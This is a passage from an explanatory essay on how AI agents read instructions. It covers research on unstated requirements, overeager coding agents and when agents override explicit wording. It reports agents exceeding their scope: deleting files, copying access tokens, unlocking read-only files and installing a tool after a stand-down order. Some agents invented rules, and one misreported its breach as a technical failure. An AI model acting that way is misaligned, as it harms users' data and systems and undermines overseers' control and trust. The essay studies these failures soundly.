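Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error in robots that infer people's preferences from their choices. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

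The robot's inference has the same form as the pragmatic listener's. If θ is a possible set of preferences, r_θ(c) is how good option c is according to those preferences, and β is how reliably people pick the best option, then

P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′))

The sum runs over the choice set, which contains every option c′ that the robot thinks the person had. The robot assumes the person rejected every option in the set except the one they chose. If the set includes an option the person didn't have, the robot learns from a rejection that never happened.

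Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the robot's list of the person's options by whether the best option was really open to the person, and by whether the list leaves out real options, adds unreal ones, or does both. They tested each class in 24 simulated cases, in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava and a robot infers what the person cares about. Regret is how much worse the robot then performs than it would have with the correct list, so negative regret means the error helped.

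| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Error in the robot's list | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds unreal options | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds unreal options | Usually too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

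There is no B1, because an option that the person lacked can be on the robot's list only if the robot added it.

In all five classes, the median regret was zero, so the error usually didn't change what the robot did. The B3 average is high because of a few disastrous cases, one with a regret of 24.7. It is also very imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because there were only 24 cases. The differences among the A classes are too small to rank them with confidence. Swapping the person's list with the robot's turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either list and each list is equally likely to be the robot's.

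It is clearer why B3 can go so wrong than how large the effect is. Suppose a user wants to free up some disk space but keep as many logs as possible. Their control panel has only two buttons, one to delete logs older than 30 days and one to delete all logs, so they press the 30-day button. An agent sees this but wrongly believes the alternative was to delete only logs older than a year. It concludes that the user wants to delete as much as possible, when in fact the user chose the button that deleted less.

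If the agent had made a B2 error by also including deleting everything in its list, the 30-day button would have been in the middle, and the agent could not have drawn such an extreme conclusion. In a similar case on the grid, a person had two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. A robot with a B3 error concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes. A robot with a B2 error correctly learned that the person disliked lava, but still thought they liked long routes.

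Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a long list of options, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. They also note that if a person does something the robot's list rules out, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. But a long list can still do harm. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

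On these figures, errors in the list matter little if the person had the best option, but can matter a lot if they didn't. For a user giving instructions, having the best option mostly means knowing enough to ask for the right thing. If a user has never heard of server B, an agent that assumes they could have mentioned it has made its list too long and will read their silence about B as a decision. This mistake does little harm, because the user can ask for B later. It is more serious when the user doesn't know about something the job requires.

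### Requirements the user doesn't know about

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. A simple retry will therefore charge customers twice. The owner hasn't mentioned double charging because they don't know it is a risk, so their silence is no evidence that they would accept it.

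This example comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish the stated requirements from the true requirements, which are what the task needs whether or not the user knows it. An agent has what they call outcome alignment if it works out the true requirements from the instruction and the project before the user runs into a problem.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 coding sessions from a public dataset to see how often users leave requirements out. The dataset, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*, holds almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. In 56% of the sampled sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that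 users added later.

For the second figure, annotators counted a requirement as inferable if the evidence had appeared at any point before the user stated it, including in error messages from the agent's own work. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents could have inferred half of the missing requirements at the start. Even by this generous test, almost half of the later requirements weren't inferable, and any interpreter would have needed to hear them from the user. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters, who may write instructions differently from other users.

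Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval to measure how well agents fill gaps in instructions when the evidence they need is available. It has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The agent can find evidence for every requirement in the project's code or records, or by running experiments. A simulated user with a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding gives the first instruction, which covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

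Each model worked under three conditions. In the literal condition, the prompt told it to treat the instruction as the complete specification and infer nothing more. In the evidence condition, the prompt told it to treat the user's messages as evidence about the project and investigate. In the full condition, it had the evidence prompt and an instruction that stated every requirement. The score is the percentage of the five requirements that the first submission met, and success means meeting all five.

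| Model | Score, literal | Score, evidence | Score, full | Success, evidence | Success, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.1 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 4.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 41.6 | 84.1 | 3.1% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 25.0% | 81.3% |
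| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 30.6 | 55.3 | 94.4 | 18.8% | 82.8% |

With the partial instruction, these eight models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points of success compared with the full specification. Part of that drop comes from the all-or-nothing measure, since missing one requirement out of five counts as failure. The scores fell by less, between 23 and 43 points. (Four small open models mostly failed even with the full specification. Liu and colleagues did not test a Claude model.)

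The evidence prompt raised scores by 16 to 34 points over the literal prompt. The gain from adding the same advice to an ordinary agent could differ, because the literal prompt forbids inference and an ordinary prompt doesn't. The first instructions covered about 14% of the requirements on average, yet the models in the table met between 26% and 50% of them under the literal prompt. Either competent work meets some requirements incidentally, or the models kept inferring even though the prompt forbade it.

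After a failed submission, the simulated user described a consequence, such as a customer who had paid twice, and the model could try again. Each model had up to four submissions in all. In the next submission, the models fixed between 37% and 59% of the violations the user had just reported. But they met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user reported a problem.

Asking the model to investigate and write a plan before making any changes did not help much either. Of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested this way, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 4 points, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost more than 10. The models often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

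The models achieved a larger share of their full-specification scores on the software tasks than on the research tasks. In software, violating an unstated requirement often produces an error that the agent sees when it runs the code. In research, the unstated requirement might be a control condition or a budget limit, and violating it causes no error, so the agent has to find it by reading the records.

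Liu and colleagues also looked for the main cause of each of 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent made up a rule in place of one the project documented, and defended it over several submissions. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. In 10, it carried out the user's mistaken idea even though the records contradicted it. The invented rules show that an agent can fail to meet a requirement by inferring the wrong thing as well as by inferring too little. More inference won't help unless the agent also checks its conclusions against the project.

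### Silence read as permission

An agent can also treat whatever the user didn't forbid as allowed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy up a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of a company's production passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, removed the junk by deleting all five files.

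Qu and colleagues built a benchmark, OverEager-Gen, to measure out-of-scope actions on harmless requests. For part of it, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had authorised. When that statement was missing, the share of scenarios in which Claude Code took at least one out-of-scope action rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 as the model, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

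These scenarios were hand-picked, and the results are not very stable. Without the passage, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% in the first set but 6.6% in a second set generated with a different random seed. The main set of 500 scenarios also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request. In that set, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no hint about scope and 11.8% of those that stated what was out of scope, a difference that could easily be chance. Stating the scope seems to matter a great deal in some situations and much less on average.

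The software around the model made a larger difference. On the same 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, another coding agent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands's tendency to ask before it continues.

A follow-up by an overlapping team casts doubt on that ranking. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. Rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations of agent and model, and this time OpenHands had the highest average, at 36.2%. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands was 42.8%, up from 1.1% in the earlier study.

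Different scoring rules probably explain much of this reversal. OverEager-Gen flags only actions its designers listed beforehand, such as deleting the password backup. SNARE also flags any run that ends with unrequested files added to the workspace or existing ones removed, even if the user would have welcomed the change. A temporary script left in the folder could therefore count as overreach.

Qu and colleagues point out that SNARE's 19.51% isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal use. SNARE ran each type of scenario a minimum number of times, then used the remaining runs on the types that had triggered the most overreach. It also altered scenarios to put pressure on the agent, for instance by claiming that the request came from a senior executive or by adding "Feel free to clean up anything else". An agent that deletes extra files after reading that sentence has arguably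 been given permission. Some scenarios also explicitly allow or forbid an action, so the figure covers both cases where the instructions state a rule and cases where they don't.

### Evidence from real coding sessions

AI companies can look for overreach in how people use their models. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes several cases from developers' own reports. OpenAI reports in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Moonshot reports that its model Kimi K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or "ambiguous user intent". Anthropic reports rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal.

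Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal traffic that outsiders can't see, so Lim and Neo developed a test that independent researchers can run. They took 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and cut each off partway. Another model then played the user and supplied command results while the model under test continued the work. A judge model could not reliably tell these continuations from the real sessions.

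In one scenario, the simulated user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." When asked whether there was a better way to handle some builds, Kimi K3 reasoned that the question "might be inviting a solution" and edited a file.

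This mistake treats a question such as "Can this order still be cancelled?" as a request, like "Can you pass the salt?". Agents have many chances to make it, because understanding existing code is the most common specific purpose of the prompts in SWE-chat, at 18.2%. However, a person who checked ten of the judge's verdicts in this scenario disagreed with three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Weighted to match the full set of audits, this result suggests that a reviewer who ignored such edits would accept only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, though ten is a very small sample.

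Another scenario required the agent to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Nobody had said why, so the lock could have been deliberate protection or a mistake in the settings. The three models tried to get around it in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the test after adding a line to the project's instructions that said read-only files must not be edited or unlocked. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions.

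The effect is much larger than in OverEager-Gen's main set, perhaps because the added line named the exact action the agents were about to take. A general statement of scope leaves them to work out whether an action falls within it. Most overreach seems to be minor. Sessions were scored from 1 to 10 for how far the agent went beyond what the user wanted and how much harm this could do. The three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1.

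An instruction can also leave out which object the user means. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on a task in a test environment deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software supports car rental businesses. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to study how such failures depend on the instruction. The benchmark has 69 tasks based on real incidents and documented tool behaviour, each with 32 versions of its instruction. The versions of a task share the same project and correct action, but vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target ("the old one" instead of a full name), and whether the action affects a shared production system.

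In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing, went further than necessary, or both 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Most of the instructions are deliberately vague, so everyday rates should be lower. Comparing versions is more useful, and it showed that vague targets were the main reason agents changed the wrong thing, while signs that a mistake would affect a shared production system hardly made them less likely to act. An agent that weighed the stakes should have become much more cautious, as in the server example when the penalty rose from 4 points to 20.

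### Missing work and unwanted work

Agents infer too little in TiGanEval and do too much in the other tests. These results are compatible because TiGanEval counts necessary work that the agent left undone, while the others count actions that nobody authorised. In a single run, an agent could fail to stop its new retry module from charging customers twice and also delete an old configuration file that it found along the way.

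The missing requirement in the shop example also concerns the retry module, which the owner asked for, while server B was outside what the user had asked the agent to touch. Almost any shop owner would want to charge customers only once, and this one probably doesn't know about the risk. If the prior probability that they want a single charge is 99% and the chance that they know about the risk is 10%, not mentioning it leaves the probability at about 99%. With server B, the prior was even and the user might well have known about it. The same reasoning can lead an agent to meet an unstated requirement of the work it is doing and to leave other files and machines alone.

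No prompt or agent in these studies has had to pass both kinds of test on the same tasks. An instruction to "treat the request as evidence" could raise an agent's TiGanEval score and also make it more likely to edit files when a user only asks a question. The designs would not reveal this, because each looks at only part of the problem:

| Test | Necessary work left undone | Unauthorised actions |
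|---|---|---|
| TiGanEval | Lowers the score | Lower the score only if they break one of the five requirements |
| OverEager-Gen | Recorded separately, for the stated task only | Raise the overeager rate |
| SNARE | Recorded separately, for the stated task only | Raise the overeager rate |
| Lim and Neo's audits | Not scored | Raise the overeagerness score |
| UnderSpecBench | Recorded as failure to take the intended action | Recorded separately, as a wrong target or excessive scope |

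An agent that did nothing would have a perfect overeager rate in OverEager-Gen, while TiGanEval wouldn't penalize an agent for rewriting half of the project as long as the five requirements held. UnderSpecBench comes closest to measuring both doing too little and doing too much, and it also separates agents that asked for clarification from those that refused or put the task off. But it always treats the action the user intended as the correct one, so it doesn't test whether an agent can discover a requirement the user doesn't know about.

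Results are mixed on whether reducing one error increases the other. In UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues found that agents more willing to act could have more apparent successes but also choose more wrong targets and take more excessive actions. In OverEager-Gen, OpenHands overstepped least and also completed slightly more of the stated tasks than Claude Code, 74.8% against 69.9%. These findings are compatible if an agent can be careful in two ways, either by declining to act, which leaves requested work undone, or by doing the requested work and touching nothing else.

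## Deciding when to override explicit wording

An agent can understand an instruction completely and still have reason to doubt it. A user might write "Delete the March backup" when the April backup is the corrupted one. The instruction is complete, but the agent has to decide whether to trust the words or its own estimate of what the user wants.

An agent that sometimes disobeys can do better on average than one that always obeys if its model of the person is correct, but it can do worse if the model is wrong. Language models also override explicit wording, but often for reasons that seem to have little to do with what the user wants.

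### What a robot can gain by disobeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a human who supervises a robot. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to take that action or another. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows what makes an action good:

reward of action a = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the action's features, such as its speed and price, and θ lists how much weight the human gives to each. The robot has to estimate θ from the orders. The human orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward / β), so they always order the best action when β is close to 0 and order at random when β is very large. (β works in the opposite direction to α in the Rational Speech Acts model.) Most of the results are for a simplified version in which one step doesn't affect the next.

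Milli and colleagues then define two quantities:

Obedience = the probability that the robot does what the human ordered

Autonomy advantage = the average reward of the robot's action − the average reward of the ordered action

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can only gain an advantage by sometimes disobeying. The main theorem is that a robot's autonomy advantage is never negative on any round if its model is correct and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given every order so far. This is because the ordered action is always one of the robot's options, so the robot switches to another only if that one has a higher expected reward. This optimal robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake.

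For example, suppose someone orders coffee or tea from a robot every morning. They always prefer the same drink, but they sometimes order the wrong one. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot starts with no idea which they prefer, and serves whichever drink is more likely to be the preferred one given the orders so far, following the latest order if there is a tie. It therefore obeys on the first two mornings. On the third, it disobeys if the first two orders match and the new one differs.

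| | Orders are right 80% of the time | Orders are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience on the third morning | 84% | 76% |
| Autonomy advantage on the third morning | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Obedience in the long run | 80% | 60% |
| Autonomy advantage in the long run | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The robot eventually gains more from the less reliable person, who makes more mistakes for it to correct. But it gains less at first, because that person's orders are weaker evidence of what they like. Milli and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations. Even when disobeying helps on average, it can be wrong in a particular case. On the third morning with the more reliable person, one in five of the robot's refusals is a mistake.

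In the 2019 ranking's terms, this is a literal robot, so choosing a literal default doesn't make a robot obedient.

### Misjudging how reliable the person is

The theorem requires a correct model, and the optimal robot is sensitive to errors in its estimate of the person's reliability. Suppose the robot knows that 90% of people prefer coffee, and a stranger orders tea. If it estimates that orders are right 80% of the time, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of coffee, so it serves coffee. If it estimates that they are right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of tea, so it serves tea. So if the stranger is a careful person whose orders are right 95% of the time, and the robot assumes an average of 80%, it will override an order it should have followed.

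Milli and colleagues also consider a maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores the prior and acts on whichever θ makes the orders most probable. This robot serves the stranger tea in both cases. More generally, misjudging β never changes what it does. The probability of an order depends only on θ/β, so if the robot's β is twice the true value, its estimate of θ doubles. This doubles every action's estimated reward, so the best action stays the same.

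The maximum-likelihood robot also tends to obey at the start. It follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, provided the weights are allowed to be large enough. It will therefore follow any first order that another robot acting on an estimate of θ would follow.

Ignoring a correct prior lowers the average score. If orders are right 80% of the time, the maximum-likelihood robot serves the right drink on 80% of first mornings, and the optimal robot on 90%. But the optimal robot achieves this by serving everyone coffee, whatever they order.

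### Missing something the person cares about

A more serious error is to leave something that matters to the person out of the model. Suppose a customer never orders the wrong drink, and wants coffee on most mornings but tea on the one morning in five when they have a sore throat. A robot that assumes they have one fixed preference sees 80% coffee orders and 20% tea orders, the same pattern it would see from a coffee drinker who orders the wrong drink one time in five. In the long run it serves coffee every morning, while an obedient robot would be right every time, so its autonomy advantage is −0.2.

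The robot can't tell from the orders alone which customer it has. If it could also observe whether the customer had a sore throat, and allowed for the possibility that this mattered, it could learn when to serve tea. Including an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, does much less harm than leaving out a relevant one. The robot might attribute a few tea orders to rain and obey them for longer than it should, but with more orders it would learn that the weather makes no difference.

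Milli and colleagues simulated a human with ten actions to choose from and ten features to care about. They drew the human's weights and the actions' features from a standard normal distribution, set β to 2, and varied how many features a maximum-likelihood robot included in its model. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, and its autonomy advantage still rose to the maximum possible. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative. They conclude that designers should err towards giving a robot too many features.

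Geometry explains part of this. Suppose a robot knows only the speed and price of three servers. One is fast and cheap, another is slow and expensive, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both. No weighting of speed and price makes the middle server the single best choice, so the robot will never follow an order to use it, even if the law requires the user's data to stay in the country where that server is. With ten random actions, an average of between four and five are ruled out this way when there are two features, and none when there are ten.

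To check its model, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders whether or not it agrees with them. For each one, the robot estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should agree with almost every order in this test, so frequent disagreement this early suggests that a feature is missing. If the actions nearly always match, the robot begins to act on its estimates. Otherwise, it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

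The check can't detect every missing feature. The robot with the sore-throated customer would pass, because a preference for tea explains any single order for tea. Only the sequence of orders is odd, and the robot already attributes that to the customer making mistakes.

### Puzzles that resemble famous ones

Language models don't usually have a list of features or an explicit estimate of θ, so it is harder to tell why they override an instruction. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 84 altered competition maths problems and 80 puzzles based on ten classic ideas. Each of the 164 problems resembles a familiar one but differs in some important condition. In the usual version of one puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the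 population never changes. One model treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and gave the Fibonacci answer.

The table compares accuracy on the altered puzzles with and without extended reasoning before the answer. For the last column, another model judged whether the early part of the reasoning reflected the altered condition.

| Model | Correct, no extended reasoning | Correct, extended reasoning | Extended reasoning reflected the altered condition |
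|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 97.7% |

Extended reasoning reduced accuracy by 20 to 31 percentage points in three cases, made little difference in two and helped in one. Qwen3-32B's reasoning was judged to reflect the altered condition nearly always, though one step resembling the correct solution was enough to count, and most of its answers were still wrong. These models are from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models make this mistake.

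Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the faulty reasoning:

- **Interpretation overload:** The model considers several readings of a straightforward condition and may drift from one to another.
- **Input distrust:** The model decides that the user made a typing or translation error. One problem stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model dismissed this as a typo.
- **Partial attention:** The model follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

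Shorter reasoning isn't a general solution. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. More reasoning effort improved o4-mini's score on both sets of altered maths problems.

Some of the errors on the maths problems may be mistakes in the answer key, so the puzzles, which are simpler, give better evidence. In one published sample, the task is to find every real x other than 1 that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the benchmark would mark the correct answer, 3, as wrong. In another, the task is to find the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1, but no least value exists.

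### Definitions that models ignore

A prompt can also give a familiar symbol a new meaning. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave three models 30 short questions about logic and circuits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each scored 90%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%. On questions that redefined a symbol or component, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7%, and Gemini scored 71.4%.

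In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", while A + B means "A or B". One prompt defined AB as A + B, and the models had to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression means "(A or B) or (not A or B)", which is always true, so the answer is 1. Claude applied the definition, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct only under the usual meaning.

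This is too little evidence to rank the models in general. The percentages for redefined terms are consistent with a set of seven questions, with one or two errors per model. Thota and colleagues call ignoring definitions the most common failure, but their list of errors includes only one such case per model. It also shows eight errors for Gemini, although a score of 80% implies six. All three models also failed two questions about memory circuits because they assumed details that the questions hadn't given.

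### Inference about intent or habit

An AI system may override explicit wording because it infers that the user meant something else, or because it learned a solution so thoroughly in training that it gives that solution regardless of the wording. A better model of the speaker would help if the system wrongly infers that the user made a mistake, but not if it isn't inferring what the user meant at all.

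Some of the puzzle errors look like inferences about intent. The model that assumed the rabbits could breed had first dismissed the literal reading as "trivial". The literal question seems pointless, like "Can you pass the salt?" taken literally, because people rarely ask how rabbits that can't breed will multiply unless they are testing the listener.

But an interpreter that suspects a slip should also consider how it could have happened. People often mistype a letter or leave out a word, but they don't write "permanently infertile" or "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident. If a model overrode these phrases because it inferred that the writer didn't mean them, the inference was a bad one.

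Telling the model that the strange condition is deliberate can help separate the causes. Overrides that come from suspecting an error should then nearly disappear, while those that come from habit should persist. Jang and colleagues tried something close to this on Qwen3-32B, with three hints that there were no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. The best hint raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, which closed 30% of the accuracy gap between the altered and original problems. On a second set of maths problems, the best hint closed 18% of the gap.

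This suggests that habit explains much of the problem, but it doesn't show exactly how much. The faulty answer keys probably account for some of the remaining gap, and some altered problems may be harder. The hints could also have helped by drawing attention to the altered condition, without changing any belief about the user.

A stronger test would present the same problem in messages from two writers, one careful and one error-prone. A model that infers intent should treat the condition as a mistake more often when the rest of the message is full of errors, while a model answering from habit would give both writers the same answer. Researchers could also ask the model what the user meant before it solves the problem. If it says the condition is deliberate and then ignores it, it is not acting on an inference about intent.

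Putting the same condition into an unfamiliar problem would be less informative, because habit and inference about intent both predict fewer overrides there. The model would have no memorised solution to fall back on, and it would also have less reason to suspect a misquotation than when someone writes an almost exact copy of a famous puzzle.

### An agent that installed a tool after being told not to

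In the puzzles, an instruction conflicts with what a model has learned, but instructions can also conflict with each other. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in a university research group that used several AI agents. The main agent's guidelines told it to ask first about anything it was uncertain of, but also to "be resourceful before asking". The agent had no rule for which instruction took priority, and no software restricted what it could install.

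The agent had recommended a new tool. A second agent, which reviewed its work, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security implications or shown a clear need for it. The lead researcher agreed to hold off, and the second agent told the first to stand down. The first agent acknowledged the message.

About six hours later, the researcher shared an article about the tool for discussion. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had found. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the agent treated this as approval and began installing the tool without waiting for confirmation. When some steps failed, it tried others that required more privileges, until the researcher noticed and stopped it.

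Cuadros and Maiga think the broad directive to be resourceful outweighed the specific prohibition. The agent's later account is consistent with this, since it said the benefits were so great that the new information "surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". But the agent had first reported the event as a technical failure caused by a missing component, and described it as a breach of policy only in a structured interview. A model's explanation for overriding an instruction can change depending on how someone asks for it, so logs of its actions are better evidence.

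This case shows that an agent can acknowledge a specific prohibition and break it the same day, with no attacker involved. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether other models would do the same. Nor does it establish that the article caused the installation, because the agent already favoured the tool and had almost unlimited access. The agent may also be bad at resolving conflicts between instructions. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the situation with and without the article and keep everything else the same.

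Cuadros and Maiga recommend enforcing such prohibitions in software, so that they don't depend on how an agent weighs one message against another. This prevents bad overrides but also good ones. For a ban on installing software, that is probably a good trade, since someone can lift the ban whenever they change their mind.

### What the developers' rules say

Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to consider intent as well as wording. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its *Model Spec* in September 2025 to clarify how to handle mistaken instructions, and in August 2026 to clarify how to handle false or unsupported premises. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI lists three reasons an instruction may not apply: it conflicts with a higher-authority instruction, a later message replaces it, or the model suspects the instruction is mistaken. The model should typically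 ignore instructions that don't apply. In its constitution, Anthropic asks for a reading that is neither too literal nor too liberal.

Two instructions from a furniture shop owner show the limits of these rules. The first is "List the new desk at $24.90." The desk cost the shop $180, and similar desks sell for about $250. The second is "List the display desk at $1." The owner wants the bargain to bring people into the shop, but hasn't said so.

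The $1 price is stranger, but the other is more likely to be a mistake. A misplaced decimal point easily turns $249.00 into $24.90, while no common slip turns it into $1. If s is the chance that a slip produces a given price and d is the chance that the owner chooses it deliberately, then

P(slip | price) = s / (s + d)

Suppose each price has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the owner's deliberate choice. If the chance of a slip is 1 in 1,000 for $24.90 and 1 in 1,000,000 for $1, the probability of a mistake is 91% for the $24.90 instruction and 1% for the $1 instruction.

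Under OpenAI's rule, a model that suspects a mistake shouldn't list the new desk at $24.90. But the rule doesn't by itself authorise the model to correct the price to $249. The *Model Spec* also tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The rule is less helpful with the $1 desk, because "suspected" could mean anything from a slight doubt to near certainty. A model that suspects a mistake whenever an instruction is unusual would ignore this one, even though it's valid.

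By Anthropic's standard, listing the new desk at $24.90 without comment would be too literal, and changing the $1 price would be too liberal. Both verdicts are right, but a model can reach them only after working out which price is the mistake. OpenAI's rule gives more guidance on what to do about a suspected mistake, but under either rule the model still has to estimate how likely a mistake is.

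OpenAI also ranks instructions by their source. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority. If the developer of the shop's software had written "Never list an item below cost", the model should refuse both prices, whatever the owner meant. The spirit of an instruction is harder to apply. A developer who wrote only "Help the owner manage prices" presumably wants the shop to make money, but a model that refused the $1 price for that reason would be reading too much into the developer's words.

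Discussing an earlier version of these rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the system needs models to follow the spirit of rules and implicit requests, but worried about where this could lead once models are capable enough and under enough logical pressure. The lab agent's claim that the benefits cancelled its orders is a small example of such reasoning, although that agent ran on a Google model.

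OpenAI's September 2025 principles for agents might not have prevented the incident either. They limit an agent to a scope the user has agreed to, but the agreement can be implicit, and the agent took "continué" as agreement. The *Model Spec* has a stricter standard for some of its own defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. If agents applied that standard to a user's prohibitions, the ban on installing the tool would have stood until the researcher clearly lifted it.

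## Choosing between acting and asking

When a shop owner tells an agent to list a $250 desk at $24.90, the agent can list it at that price, list it at the $249 the owner probably meant, or ask. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the agent has to judge when a question is appropriate. Decision theory gives a more exact answer, but that answer depends on how well the agent estimates its own uncertainty. Many current agents go wrong before they reach that calculation, because they don't notice that they need information only the user can give them.

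### Working out the threshold

Suppose that a correct action earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and a question costs 5, as in the block game with Pia and Lisa. If the user always answers correctly, asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Acting on a reading that has probability c of being right earns an average of

10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

This is more than 5 only when c is above 75%. If a wrong action loses 100 points, acting earns 110c − 100, and the threshold rises to 105/110, or about 95.5%. In general, if a correct action gains G, a wrong one loses L and a question costs k, the agent should act when

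c > 1 − k/(G + L)

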